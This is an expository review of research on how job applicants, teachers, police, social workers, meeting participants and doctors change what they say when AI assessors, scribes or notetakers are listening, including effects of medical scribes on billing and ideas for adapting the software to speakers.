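To tell whether an AI scribe has improved or whether it and its users have adapted to each other, a hospital could run the old and new versions on visits recorded before and after a software update, and have people score all four sets of notes. If the new version did better on both sets of visits, the software would simply have improved. If each version did best on the visits recorded while it was in use, the scribe and its users would have adapted to each other.

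## Job applicants, teachers, police officers and others who speak for an AI listener

Some police departments now use software to draft reports from body-camera audio, some social workers use it to write up their visits, and many offices use it to take minutes. Like ambient scribes, these systems document what people say. Other systems score what people say, or use a recording to score the speaker. A doctor who mumbles a finding loses a minute typing it in, but a job applicant with a low score may never speak to a recruiter. Scoring should therefore give people a stronger reason to change how they present themselves. Most of the careful experiments are about hiring.

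### Applicants who expect an AI to assess them

In *AI assessment changes human behavior*, Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse (2025) report 12 studies, with 13,342 participants, of how people behave when they believe an AI will assess them. They expected people to see AI as logical and poor at intuition, and so to stress their analytical side.

In one study, 513 people imagined applying to an invented college. Half read that an AI would assess how they approached a task, and the other half read that a person would. Neither group was told what the task was. Those who expected an AI described their approach as more analytical (6.00 versus 5.59 on a seven-point scale) and less intuitive (4.20 versus 4.82).

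People polish their self-descriptions for any assessor, so another study of 1,138 people included a group who described themselves without expecting to be assessed. Their average for analytical thinking was 5.42, compared with 5.60 for people expecting a human assessor and 5.85 for people expecting an AI. The difference from the unassessed group was therefore more than twice as large for people expecting an AI. Some participants answered again at least four days later, expecting the other kind of assessor. If an employer had required a score of at least 6, 27% of them would have got the job only under AI assessment. Some of these people would probably have reached 6 on a second attempt anyway, because few people answer the same questions identically twice.

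People can rate themselves highly on everything, so the researchers also made them choose. They invited 1,789 people to apply for a real research pool by ranking eight attributes, four analytical and four intuitive, by how well each described them. The ranks of the four analytical attributes add up to 10 if they take the top four places and 26 if they take the bottom four. The median sum was 18, an even mix, among people who believed a person would judge the ranking, and 16 among those who expected an algorithm. The difference is as if the typical applicant had moved one analytical attribute up past two intuitive ones.

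Two further experiments tested whether beliefs about AI cause the shift. When people first wrote down why their expectations of the algorithm might be wrong, their rankings matched those of people who expected a human assessor. People who instead wrote down why an algorithm might be able to judge emotions and intuition ranked the analytical attributes lower than those who expected a human assessor. A final study copied a common hiring practice, in which an AI assesses candidates first and a human makes the decision. The shift was smaller but remained.

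These results are convincing evidence of what people choose to emphasise. They are less useful for judging how people speak, because participants rated and ranked themselves and nobody recorded them talking. Most participants also came from an online panel and had little to lose. The evidence from real applicants is weaker. Freelancers who applied for an event-planning job described themselves as slightly more analytical when the advert mentioned an AI assessor (4.41 against 4.02), but the researchers could not guarantee random assignment, and the question asked applicants to convince the AI or the recruiter. Among 1,421 people who had taken an employer's game-based test, those who more strongly suspected that an algorithm was involved also reported adjusting their behaviour more, but the correlation was only 0.12.

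Nobody had told the participants what the assessor valued, so they adapted to what they guessed it valued. Goergen and colleagues point out that the guess may be wrong, since AI systems are getting better at detecting emotion. An applicant for a nursing job who plays down their intuition could get a lower score from the software and give the hospital a less accurate picture of them.

### Recorded interviews

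In a one-way video interview, an applicant records answers to set questions and nobody responds. This is the closest hiring comes to a clinician speaking for an AI scribe, though there is no equivalent of the patient. In *From Opacity to Transparency*, Lakhiwal, Liu and colleagues had 466 people record such interviews for an invented management job. Participants had 90 seconds to prepare each answer and up to 90 seconds to give it. One question asked what they would do about a mistake that no one else had noticed.

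The researchers told a third of the participants that a person would evaluate their video and another third that an AI would. They told the rest that an AI would evaluate it and explained how. According to the University of Georgia's *Interviewing with AI?*, the explanation covered facial expressions, the sentiment of the words and particular keywords, along with the qualities the system rated, such as teamwork and work style. Afterwards participants rated how much they agreed that they had, for example, invented accomplishments or borrowed other people's experiences.

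People who knew only that an AI would evaluate them admitted to making more things up than those who expected a person, by 0.45 points on a seven-point scale. They also felt more stressed and reported less honest self-promotion, meaning that they did less to make the evaluator aware of skills they really had. People who had read the explanation did not differ significantly from those who expected a person. Tripling the bonus for a good interview, from $4 to $12, did not change this pattern.

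An invented job is a poor test of how people behave when they want a real one. The researchers therefore paid people $3 for a 200-word piece of writing and let them apply for a second, two-hour job that paid $50 and had 100 places. The 398 who applied recorded a video interview, and the results were much the same as for the invented job. Applicants' admissions of making things up were 0.42 points higher with an AI whose criteria were not explained than with a human evaluator, and explaining the AI's criteria removed most of the difference. Explaining a human evaluator's criteria had no effect, perhaps because people already have a fair idea of what interviewers look for.

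People may not admit to lying, and the average answer was only 1.5 out of 7, so the researchers also recruited 398 outside evaluators, most of whom had interviewed job candidates before. Each read one applicant's writing sample, watched the interview and judged how much the applicant had embellished. They saw the most embellishment in interviews for the unexplained AI (3.55, against 2.92 for a human evaluator and 3.05 for the explained AI), and rated those applicants' performance lowest. The answers were also scored separately for signs of a truthful account, such as unexpected complications and corrections, but these scores agreed only weakly with what the applicants had admitted.

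The embellishment did not help the employer, and in the first experiment the software did not penalise it. The interview platform gave each person an "affinity" score, which its maker describes as covering traits such as trustworthiness and cooperation. The software calculated the score from facial expressions, including movements of the cheeks and eyebrows, and not from what people said. People who faced the unexplained AI admitted the most embellishment, yet they averaged 61.4 out of 100, compared with 56.8 in each of the other two groups. When Lakhiwal and colleagues gave human evaluators the AI's ratings, the evaluators relied on them and discounted their own judgement.

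Here the explanation made applicants more honest, although employers often fear that applicants will game any criteria they publish. This is probably because people who don't know the rules try everything. The finding also bears on laws in the European Union, Illinois and New York City that require organisations to be open about AI assessment. If organisations tell applicants only that an AI will evaluate the interview, those applicants have about as much information as the group that embellished most had.

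### An experiment that found the opposite

Langer, König and Hemsing ran an earlier, similar experiment with voice recordings in *Is anybody listening?* (2020). They told half of 124 people, mostly German students, that software would evaluate their mock interview, and the other half that a human would. Those who expected software reported less deception, gave shorter answers and felt they had fewer chances to perform. The literature review in *Expecting Too Much, Getting Too Little* (2026) reports that applicants in other studies of AI interviews also speak less, show fewer expressions and do less to manage the impression they make, largely because of stress, uncertainty and the lack of any response.

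The two sets of findings conflict on deception, and the samples don't settle the matter. Lakhiwal and colleagues had more participants, real money at stake and outside evaluators who broadly confirmed the self-reports, so their result deserves more weight for paid work in the United States. But the difference may be real. Someone recording their voice for a machine in about 2020 may not have known how to impress it and so said little. By the time of the later study, applicants had more reason to believe that a machine would register a good story. Goergen and colleagues also cite work by Suen and Hung in which faking varied with the design of the interview system and the presence of a human interviewer. Like the Hawthorne effect, the way people talk to an AI assessor probably varies with the circumstances.

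Langer's study is also unusual in finding that people's speech itself changed. Their answers were shorter, which is easy to measure and gives a human or automated evaluator less to go on. Doctors have the opposite incentive with an ambient scribe, because saying more gets them a fuller draft. Both reactions make sense if people are fitting what they say to what they think the software can use.

### Feedback on how teachers talk

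Teachers in several trials were told how often they did something in class, and no job or grade depended on the count. Demszky, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Can Automated Feedback Improve Teachers' Uptake of Student Ideas?*, studied uptake, in which a teacher builds on something a student has said. If a student says a loop "just keeps going", for example, the teacher might ask what would make it stop. Software called M-Powering Teachers analysed lesson transcripts and showed instructors how often they did this.

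The randomized trial covered 1,136 instructors in an online programming course. Demszky and colleagues found that the feedback increased uptake by 13%. They also found suggestive evidence that students were more satisfied and completed more assignments.

Student satisfaction and assignment completion matter because an instructor can raise the uptake count without teaching any better. Repeating each answer back ("So you're saying the loop keeps going") might count as uptake and give the student nothing new. Software presumably counted the uptake in the trial too, since few research teams could code the talk of more than a thousand instructors by hand. A rise in the count could therefore mean that instructors had learned to respond to students, or that they had learned to produce sentences the software recognises. More satisfied students and more finished assignments would favour the first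 explanation, but the evidence for them is not strong enough to rule out the second.

Online courses also suit such a tool because each speaker has a microphone. *Automated Feedback Improves Teachers' Questioning Quality in Brick-and-Mortar Classrooms* (2024) reports the same group's preregistered randomised trial of a version for ordinary schools, with 224 maths and science teachers in Utah. The trial looked at focusing questions, which ask students to explain their own thinking instead of steering them towards a set answer. The feedback improved teachers' questioning but, according to the working paper by Demszky and Liu, did not change their other teaching practices.

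One would expect such a narrow change if people adjust the behaviour that is measured, but also if a modest tool did its one job well. A teacher who asks better questions has improved, even if nothing else changed. In interviews with 13 of the teachers, some valued the chance to reflect, while others doubted the accuracy of the feedback, worried about privacy or had no time for it. Teachers who distrust a count have little reason to change how they talk to improve it.

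The feedback is meant to help teachers, and the trials can't show how teachers would talk if a head teacher used the same count to score them in performance reviews. Call centres ought to offer a comparison, because managers there use software to score staff on their tone and wording, but most of the public evidence on how staff change their speech for it consists of anecdotes and vendors' claims.

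### Body cameras that draft the report

Axon, which makes body cameras for police, sells a program called Draft One that writes the first version of an officer's report. It has the same limits as an ambient scribe. According to the digital-rights group EFF, it applies a variant of ChatGPT to the camera's audio and does not process the video. The draft contains bracketed placeholders for the officer to deal with.

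Officers have a reason to narrate what they see, because a knife on a car seat appears in the AI's draft report only if someone mentions it. They already speak "for the benefit of the tape" in recorded interviews with suspects, and they talk to each other constantly at a scene, which may make narrating easier for them than for a doctor alone with a patient. Fortune (2024) describes an Oklahoma City sergeant whose draft included the colour of a getaway car, which another officer had mentioned but the sergeant didn't remember hearing.

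Police officers who narrate for a report can gain from misdescribing events, which is seldom true of doctors describing a knee. The report may become evidence against the person under arrest. If an officer calls out "he's reaching for something", the audio records that claim, and software that ignores the video can't check it. The same words may also be a sincere warning to a colleague.

No published study seems to have measured whether officers talk differently once a program drafts their reports. The best experiment, a randomised trial in one police department, measured time instead. It was the first study of the tool by criminologists and is cited by the ACLU (2024), an American civil-liberties organisation that is critical of the technology. Officers who used the tool finished their reports no faster than officers who wrote their own. If that holds elsewhere, officers have less reason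 to adapt their speech to the software than its advertising suggests. The sergeant in Oklahoma City got a draft in eight seconds for a report that would normally have taken him 30 to 45 minutes, but a draft still needs checking, and the trial is stronger evidence than one satisfied officer's experience. The trial dates from 2024 or earlier, so the software may have improved since.

Outsiders would struggle to fill the gap because, according to EFF, Axon designed the program so that neither police chiefs nor researchers can meaningfully audit its use. But researchers could do a useful study without Axon's help. They could take body-camera footage from before and after a department adopted the program and count how often officers describe something plainly visible in the picture. Footage from a department without the program would show whether the habit was growing anyway.

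### Social workers on home visits

British social workers have taken up AI transcription quickly. According to CASCAIDr (2026), which advises on social care law, the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies data and AI, interviewed 39 social workers and managers in 17 English and Scottish local authorities between spring and autumn 2025. Imogen Parker of the institute (*Scribe and prejudice?*, 2026) sees promise in the tools because they could give social workers considerably more time with the people in their care, but she warns of serious consequences if nobody reviews the output properly.

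Interviews like these can show what social workers value and fear, but not how often they say something for the software or whether parents tell them less. *What do the public think about artificial intelligence note-taking tools* (Meers, Leishman and colleagues, 2026) has a similar limit because it concerns attitudes, and attitudes to scribes in medicine turned out to be an unreliable guide to what patients do.

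The medical pattern may also fit social work badly. In a home visit, the important evidence is often something the social worker sees, such as an empty fridge or a child who goes quiet when an adult comes in. A doctor can say "no swelling" to a patient with only a little awkwardness, but a social worker can't tell a parent "the child looks frightened of you" for the sake of the transcript. Social workers will therefore have to add such observations afterwards, as the Toronto-area doctors did with their worst findings, and a fluent draft may make the observations easier to forget. This is an inference from the nature of the work. To test it, a study would have to compare social workers' own notes of a visit with the draft.

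One incentive to use AI tools in children's social care is to reduce workload. Research in Practice's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in case recording* (2025) is part of a British government project with that aim. But a case record can influence decisions about a family's children, so parents have at least as much reason as patients to be careful about what they say.

### Meetings with an AI notetaker

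An AI notetaker documents a meeting, but it also ranks what people said, because its summary has room for only some of it. Schneier on Security's *AI Summarization Optimization* argues that people exploit this by phrasing remarks for the software instead of trying to persuade colleagues, so that the official summary treats their view as authoritative. For example, someone who wants a cost estimate on the record might repeat it and call it the main point of the meeting. Speakers would then be competing for space in the summary, which would blur the line between documenting and scoring. The argument is plausible, but the essay doesn't measure how often people do this.

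People also have reasons to hold back. Clifford Chance's *When AI Joins the Meeting* (2026) describes an American case in which an AI notetaker kept recording after one participant had left, then circulated allegedly discriminatory remarks made by those who remained. People who have heard of such a case may save frank remarks, as well as discriminatory ones, until the software is off. ASAE's *Global Effects of Recording Online Meetings* (2026) reports that some qualitative studies suggest recording has a chilling effect. It also notes that video calls themselves disrupt turn-taking and make people monitor themselves more. A study comparing recorded video calls with unrecorded in-person meetings could not separate the effects of recording from those of video.

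The most precise figure in circulation, that women speak 9% more when someone records the meeting, points the other way. ScreenApp, which sells recording software, repeats it from another vendor, Read AI. Verifying it would require measuring how much women speak when nobody is recording, which is difficult for a product that works by recording. There are good reasons to expect both narrating and withholding in meetings, but no reliable measurement of either.

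### Scored talk and documented talk

How people adapt seems to depend on how much is at stake in what they say and whether they find out how the system assessed them.

| Who is speaking | What depends on their words | Whether they see the result | Best evidence that they change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Job applicants | Getting the job | Rarely more than a yes or no | Randomised experiments, mostly on self-descriptions |
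| Teachers in the trials | Their own reflection | Yes, as regular feedback | Randomised trials that measured teaching talk |
| Doctors with a scribe | Time spent correcting, and the quality of the note | Yes, in each draft | Interviews and a little observation |
| Police officers | A report that may become evidence | Yes, in each draft | None on speech |
| Social workers | A record that informs decisions about a family | Yes, in each draft | Interviews |
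| People in meetings | What colleagues remember and act on | Often, in the summary | Arguments and vendors' figures |

Applicants have the strongest incentive to adapt, but they are also the worst informed. A rejected applicant doesn't learn which answer hurt them, so they can hold a mistaken theory about the software through any number of interviews. Teachers had little at stake and still changed, because they got repeated feedback on one habit. Doctors are more like the teachers, since they can see what the software missed in each draft. This suggests that high stakes make people want to adapt, and feedback lets them do it accurately. Police officers have both, so the lack of research on their speech is a more serious gap than the lack of research on meetings.

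The evidence on scoring is better partly because scoring is easier to study. A researcher can tell participants in one sentence on a screen that an AI will assess them, even if no AI exists. Studying documentation requires working software, real conversations and people who will use the drafts. The shortage of experiments on documentation therefore doesn't mean that people change their speech and behaviour less when an AI documents what they say.

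The hiring experiments could easily be extended to include applicants who are told that an AI will only transcribe and summarise their answers for a human to judge. Goergen and colleagues compared an AI assessor with a human one, with both together and with none, and Lakhiwal and colleagues compared an AI evaluator with a human one, but neither study included this condition. If these applicants talked like people facing a human, the change in behaviour would come from being scored by an AI. If they talked like people facing an AI evaluator, AI transcription and summary would be enough to cause it.

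## Who is adapting to whom

Job applicants have to guess what an AI assessor values, but doctors can get advice from suppliers, hospital leaders and other clinicians on how to speak to an AI scribe. Most of this advice is sensible. But notes go to insurers as well as to the next doctor, so a doctor who chooses their words to suit the note may be serving those readers as well as the patient.

### Advice on speaking to a scribe

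One supplier's short online guide, *How to Speak to Scribe*, advises clinicians to tell the software what the consultation is about and to narrate clearly, because it sorts the key information under set headings instead of writing down every word. A human scribe would work out the subject from the patient's first complaint. A capable language model ought to manage this too, so the advice may already be out of date.

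Speaking for a scribe is harder when a patient has a lump that might be cancer than when they have a rash, which is why the Toronto-area doctor P10 kept her full description of a lump for the note instead of saying it aloud. Some commentators think speaking for a scribe takes almost no effort. John Lynn of Healthcare IT Today, quoted by the Association of Health Care Journalists, says clinicians simply voice what they are thinking, such as which type of rash a patient has.

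Lee Schwamm, chief digital health officer at Yale New Haven Health in Connecticut, gives a better reason to think aloud. He says in HCPLive's *AI Scribes Help Reduce Burnout, With Lee Schwamm, MD* (2025) that doctors used to write notes for colleagues and for billing, but patients can now read them, so explaining a diagnosis and the options during the visit has become part of earning their trust. He thinks doctors who have already organized their notes well, see few patients or spend most of the visit on the examination may be better off without a scribe. Schwamm volunteers on a research advisory committee for Abridge, which makes a scribe.

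Kuhn gives the most detailed advice, under the headings Choose, Capture and Check. Before the visit, the clinician decides whether to use an AI scribe. Kuhn advises caution when the visit involves an interpreter, several relatives, emotional distress or slurred speech, or when the note will depend mostly on the physical examination. During the visit, the clinician says findings, reasoning and the plan aloud, names speakers where necessary, and pauses the scribe for anything that should stay out of the note. If a patient gives the wrong dose and then corrects it, the clinician should say the earlier dose was wrong and repeat the right one. Afterwards, the clinician checks the draft for the errors that scribes typically make.

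Kuhn based these steps on how the software works and where it tends to fail, not on a trial of them. Nearly every instruction under Capture makes up for a particular weakness in the software. Clinicians name speakers because the software confuses voices, and restate corrections because it may keep the earlier version. The advice is for clinicians, although patients do much of the talking.

In the intensive-care interviews by Jalilian and colleagues, one senior doctor described the adapting as mutual: "The AI has to learn you and you have to learn the AI." The same doctor never trusts an AI and would check any note before letting it be filed. Another expected the team to change how it spoke on ward rounds so that the AI scribe would work as well as possible. Staff also wanted the software to fit them. Some senior doctors preferred a short narrative and others a fixed template, and some hoped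 to refine the format as they gained experience. The researchers were unsure whether suppliers could support this. Staff need the supplier's help to change the software, but not to change how they speak on the next round.

### What a fuller note is worth

American insurers generally pay doctors more for visits that involve more complex problems, and the note has to justify the higher payment. Suppose a doctor takes a patient's weak kidneys into account when adjusting their diabetes medicine. If the doctor mentions the kidneys aloud, the AI scribe can record a second condition and a harder decision, which may support a higher billing code. Doctors and hospitals therefore have a financial reason to narrate, besides saving time on typing.

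The best study of billing is *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes and Physician Financial Productivity* (Holmgren, Fenton and colleagues, 2026), from the University of California, San Francisco. It followed 1,565 physicians from January 2023 to April 2025, of whom 698 adopted a scribe. It compared how billing changed over time for adopters and non-adopters, to cancel out fixed differences between doctors and trends affecting everyone. It measured billing in relative value units (RVUs), the points that American payers use to price medical services.

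Physicians with an AI scribe billed 1.81 more relative value units (RVUs) a week than those without one and saw 0.80 more patients. According to UCSF's own summary, these are increases of 5.8% and 2.8%, so roughly half of the extra billing came from more visits and half from billing more per visit. The gain is worth $3,044 a year per physician at Medicare's 2025 rates. Insurers did not reject more of these physicians' claims.

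The two groups' billing followed similar paths before the scribes arrived, which makes the result more convincing. But the physicians chose whether and when to start, so if some took up a scribe just as they wanted to see more patients, the study could wrongly attribute the increase in their billing to the scribe. The study also can't show whether the extra RVUs reflect more care, more accurate coding or upcoding (billing for more than the visit justified). Accepted claims don't settle this, since insurers may accept upcoded ones.

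Other figures are larger but less reliable. Bruce (2026), in *AI scribes, billing tools drive up healthcare costs*, reports that one health system gained $1,004 per provider a month, about four times the San Francisco figure, according to the Peterson Health Technology Institute (PHTI), a non-profit that evaluates health technology. Dai, Kvedar and Polsky (2025), in *Policy brief*, cite an 11% rise in work RVUs at Riverside Health in Virginia, a figure published by Abridge, whose scribe Riverside uses. They also cite a study at Texas Oncology, where diagnoses recorded per visit rose from 3.0 to 4.1.

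Trilliant Health's *Increased Outpatient Coding Intensity Following Hospital Adoption of AI-Enabled Scribing* found that visits at six large health systems shifted towards higher-paying codes between 2018 and 2024. The company thinks the shift probably reflects documentation that follows the billing rules more closely. But AI scribes can't explain all of it, because scribes based on language models spread only towards the end of that period and the rules for coding office visits changed in 2021.

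Insurers have published much bigger estimates. *Hospitals say they're losing the AI billing war* (Emerson, 2026) reports a Blue Cross Blue Shield study that put the added cost of AI-assisted coding at $942 million through 2025. TechTarget's *How AI scribes are shifting coding intensity reimbursement* cites an estimate of about $2.3 billion from Blue Health Intelligence, a data company linked to the same group of insurers. Both estimates cover AI in billing generally, so scribes account for only part of them. Insurers also gain from showing that hospitals charge too much. In *Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs* (LaPointe, 2026), companies that make the billing tools blame the billing system instead.

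At a meeting of hospitals, insurers, technology companies and officials that PHTI held in January 2026, both insurers and providers accepted that billing had become more intensive, according to Axios' *Future of Health Care*. Axios' *How AI is making health care even less affordable* (2026) reports that the consultancy PwC expects medical costs in American employers' health plans to rise by 9% in 2027 and counts scribes and documentation software among the largest causes. But the overall effect on spending is uncertain, according to *AI for Medical Notes and Coding* (2026), a briefing from GAO, the US Congress's audit office. The University of Minnesota School of Public Health is leading a nationwide study of the question.

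Higher bills may be correct. Dai and colleagues point out that busy clinicians often leave out longstanding conditions or understate how hard a decision was, so a fuller note may be fairer. But even accurate coding can raise costs, as PHTI's *Administrative AI* (2026) notes, and patients may then pay more for the same care. Penn Medicine's *Ambient documentation FAQs* tell patients that the scribe adds no cost for them or their insurer. There is presumably no separate charge for the software, but a higher billing code would still cost somebody more.

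Insurers have started to respond. Dai and colleagues report that in October 2025 the insurer Cigna began lowering many claims for the two most complex kinds of office visit by one billing level unless the notes clearly justified the higher one. If insurers also lower their basic rates, doctors who never used a scribe will earn less for the same work. Some may then adopt one, and change how they speak to suit it, to recover their old income.

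None of these studies measured speech. Billing could rise because the software records more of an unchanged conversation, and the San Francisco physicians may have talked as before. Clinicians do, however, link the tools to billing. In *An Evaluation of AI‐Generated Clinical Notes in the OpenNotes Era*, an analysis of what clinicians say about these tools, many valued them for supporting billing codes and capturing the wording that payers require.

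### Prompts while the patient is in the room

Some newer tools could influence the conversation directly. American insurers often require doctors to get approval before certain treatments, and getting it can take days. PHTI describes two efforts to get approval during the visit, the Optum Real platform and a joint project between the insurer Highmark and Abridge. Such tools compare the conversation or the note with the insurer's rules and show the doctor what is missing.

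In one of PHTI's examples, a doctor requests 18 sessions of physiotherapy when the guideline supports 12. The software shows that the insurer could approve 12 immediately and lists what the insurer would need to approve more. In another, a patient qualifies for a follow-up scan, but the request lacks some information, and the software shows the doctor what to collect before the patient leaves.

This could spare patients a lot of trouble. Cleveland Clinic tested a related Optum system for approving prescriptions and reported 68% fewer denials for missing information and 88% fewer appeals. These results are self-reported by the partners, and PHTI describes existing examples of approval during a visit as narrow and not yet ready for wide use.

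Prompts would also lead doctors to ask questions on behalf of insurers. Suppose an insurer pays for a back scan only after six weeks of exercises. The doctor sees the rule on the screen and asks whether the patient has done the exercises. The patient, who takes it for a medical question, admits to doing only two weeks and doesn't get the scan. The doctor might have asked anyway, and the answer might be a good reason to wait. But a patient who knew the purpose of the question might have explained that the exercises made the pain worse. Doctors could deal with this by telling patients that the insurer needs to know.

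Other prompts are meant to find extra diagnoses. In Medicare Advantage, private plans cover older Americans and receive more public money for members with more serious diagnoses. Dai and colleagues note that hospitals have long used reminders in their record systems to get clinicians to add such diagnoses. A scribe could give these reminders while the patient is still talking. A question about breathlessness might then lead to earlier treatment for heart failure, or only to a higher payment for the plan.

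Researchers could separate these effects by randomly turning the prompts on and off and recording the visits. They would count the questions doctors asked after a prompt, measure how often the answers changed the treatment, and check whether patients raised fewer concerns of their own.

### Four views of the adapting

On one view, people who speak for a scribe are adjusting their speech to a listener, as they always do. This explains why so many doctors learn to narrate without training, and why they can return to ordinary talk in the next sentence. But recipient design between people works in both directions. The nurse in the trauma room said "Thanks", and a puzzled patient can frown. An ambient scribe usually gives no such feedback, so the speaker does all the adjusting. The patient also has less choice of listener than someone who decides to talk to a colleague.

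Schwamm's argument supports the more hopeful view that speaking for a scribe is a useful discipline and makes medicine more open. Several doctors who narrate think it helps their patients understand more. Intensive-care staff saw a similar benefit for colleagues. A checklist guides the conversation when surgeons hand a patient over to intensive care, but often nobody documents what was said. One trainee thought that requiring a note would make people use the checklist. The researchers add that hospital managers could then monitor how well staff hand patients over. Some trainees were uneasy about being watched, and one compared the scribe to a panopticon, a prison designed so that inmates never know when a guard is looking.

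Hospitals could also teach doctors to explain themselves without recording anyone, and changes that improve the note do not always help the patient. There is no good evidence that patients understand more when doctors use a scribe, since the large Emory survey found no significant difference.

A third view is that speakers are doing unpaid work to make up for the software's limits. Kuhn's Capture instructions read like a list of such tasks. The burden is heaviest for people whose accents, dialects or voices the software handles badly. In *EvolveCaptions* (Wu and Jain, 2026), deaf and hard-of-hearing people who use automatic captions described slowing down, rehearsing what they would say, moving to quieter rooms, or giving up and typing. One became anxious in work meetings about not pronouncing words clearly enough.

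This view fits doctors less well than patients, because doctors get time in return. Kuhn cites a study of 8,581 clinicians at five academic centres, in which those who adopted a scribe spent 16 minutes less on documentation for every eight hours of scheduled patient time. A patient who has to put a pointing gesture into words, or repeat an answer more clearly, does so during their own appointment. They may get more eye contact in return, but they get the saved time only if the doctor spends it on them.

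Segal, Allen and colleagues (2026), in *Digital morphine*, an editorial about British general practice, argue that doctors should spend any time AI scribes save on longer visits for patients with several illnesses. They say clinicians adopt scribes to get through the day, while managers hope to fit in more patients. They also say scribes don't increase the number of patients doctors see. The San Francisco study did find an increase, but of less than one patient a week, which is too small to solve a shortage of appointments.

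The most critical view is that insurers and suppliers are starting to decide what people say in the consulting room. Insurers write the rules, suppliers build products around them, and doctors learn from drafts and prompts what to mention. Dai and colleagues report that the supplier Ambience Healthcare advertised its product in 2025 partly on its benefits for hospital billing. A company that makes money this way has more reason to help doctors say what insurers pay for than to help patients say what worries them. Defenders can answer that billing rules shaped notes long before AI, that doctors still choose their words and must approve every note, and that the evidence so far is about bills rather than speech. But prompts could affect speech too, because they reach the doctor while there is still time to ask another question.

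The views differ on three points that anyone can check in a particular clinic. The table shows what would have to be true of a clinic for each view to describe it correctly.

| View | Who sets the target | Who bears the cost | Who can change the system |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary recipient design | The speaker, by judging what the listener needs | Both sides, since listeners also make an effort | The listener, during the conversation |
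| A useful discipline | The doctor, for the patient's benefit | Mostly the doctor | The doctor, who can speak differently or switch the scribe off |
| Unpaid work | The supplier, through what the software can't pick up | Speakers, especially those it mishears | The supplier |
| Control by payers and suppliers | Insurers and suppliers, through billing rules and prompts | Patients, and whoever pays premiums or taxes | Insurers, suppliers and regulators |

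Recipient design describes what speakers do with a scribe, but half of the usual process is missing because most scribes don't respond during the visit. A doctor who explains a heart examination because patients like to know what is happening fits the second row, and a patient with a strong accent who repeats every answer fits the third. Both can happen in one visit. The fourth row fits an American clinic with insurance prompts better than a British or Dutch practice. Dai and colleagues note that the English health service also ties some payments to recorded diagnoses, but probably with less money at stake.

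### Two-way alignment

AI alignment researchers try to make AI systems behave as people intend. In 2024 Hua Shen and colleagues reviewed more than 400 papers and argued that alignment has to run in both directions. People shape AI systems to fit human values, but they also have to adjust to the systems by learning how they work, judging their output critically and keeping control over their own use of them. The intensive-care doctor's remark expresses the same idea.

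Adjusting in this sense means more than doing what suits the software. Kuhn's advice comes close because he explains why each error arises, and a clinician who understands the causes can decide when to narrate, type or leave the scribe off. *How to Speak to Scribe* also explains its advice, but only to help the clinician produce better input. The intensive-care trainees wanted broader teaching. One complained that everyone expected AI to transform their work but "no one is teaching us anything about it".

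In a consultation, the way a doctor and an AI scribe adapt to each other can also affect the patient and the insurer. The scribe could produce complete drafts that need no corrections while the patient says less and the insurer pays more. Neither the doctor nor the scribe's supplier would see anything wrong. Judging whether the adaptation has gone well therefore also requires asking patients and checking the bills.

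### Fitting the software to the speaker

Suppliers could do some of the adapting. The simplest way is for the scribe to prompt the doctor to clarify anything unclear, as well as giving the alerts about serious omissions that the Toronto researchers suggested. Speech recognition software can estimate how likely it is that each word is correct. Wu and Jain mention a system called Adapt4Me that has users resolve uncertain words and uses their answers to improve. A doctor could confirm whether a patient said "fifteen" or "fifty" while the patient was still there. To limit interruptions, the scribe should prompt the doctor only about errors that matter.

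Billing prompts and clarifying questions could look the same on the screen. To tell them apart, a hospital could count how many questions concern the patient's problem and how many concern payment. It could also ask the supplier to label any that come from an insurer, so that the doctor can tell the patient.

A visible sign of recording would help people who hold back because they don't know whether the scribe is on. Intensive-care staff suggested a light or similar signal, because colleagues and relatives join ward rounds after the opening announcement. In a clinic, a button within the patient's reach would let them pause the scribe without asking, although pressing it would reveal as much as asking. The software could also pause itself routinely before sensitive questions, so that doctors didn't have to remember to do it.

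The software can also adapt to a person's voice. Wu and Jain built EvolveCaptions, which adjusts a speech-recognition model to one deaf or hard-of-hearing speaker. A hearing partner corrects the captions while the person speaks. For each corrected word, a language model writes a short sentence for the speaker to record. If the captions showed "fok" for "fork", the sentence might be "She picked up the fork from the table." The speaker can change or reject any correction and skip any recording. The system then retrains the speech-recognition model on the recordings, which takes less than a minute.

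Twelve speakers tested the software by reading five scripts of about 600 words each, with a round of corrections and recordings after each of the first four. The median word error rate fell from 50% to 35%, and all 12 speakers had a lower rate at the end than at the start. The speakers recorded a median of about four and a half minutes of speech. Several noticed that the software had stopped making particular mistakes, and one said it felt like "teaching the application my voice".

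The system still got more than a third of the words wrong. The researchers used a small model because they could retrain it quickly, and a larger one would probably have started with fewer errors. Scripted speech is also easier to caption than conversation. Speakers found the recording tiring and would do it for work meetings but not for casual talk. Their partners made an average of 72 corrections or markings in a 90-minute session. But speakers expected to record less as the software improved, whereas someone who slows down for ordinary captions has to do it every time.

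A scribe could learn a doctor's voice in a similar way from the corrections doctors already make to its drafts, but the supplier would need to know which corrections fixed misheard words. Learning patients' voices would be harder, since they may visit only a few times a year. A clinic could store a voice profile for each patient, but the people most wary of recording are the least likely to agree. Patients whom software often mishears could instead keep a profile on their own phone and share it for one visit. That would leave them in control, but every supplier would have to accept the same kind of profile.

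Some solutions to one problem make another worse. The camera glasses that the pharmacists wore save people from reading labels aloud, but they film the patient, who might then hold back more. Dai and colleagues recommend comparing a random sample of recordings with the signed notes to check whether notes are drifting towards what insurers pay for. GAO points out that some products don't keep recordings, which makes this check harder. But many patients would prefer that recordings be deleted. A hospital could keep a small random sample, with the patients' permission, and delete the rest quickly.

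Doctors and patients can't make most of these changes themselves. Hospitals have more influence because they choose the product. Dai and colleagues advise judging suppliers' claims by clinical and practical results rather than by higher billing codes. A hospital that followed this advice could ask competing suppliers to show how much their drafts leave out when the doctor talks normally, and how many more errors they make for patients with strong accents.
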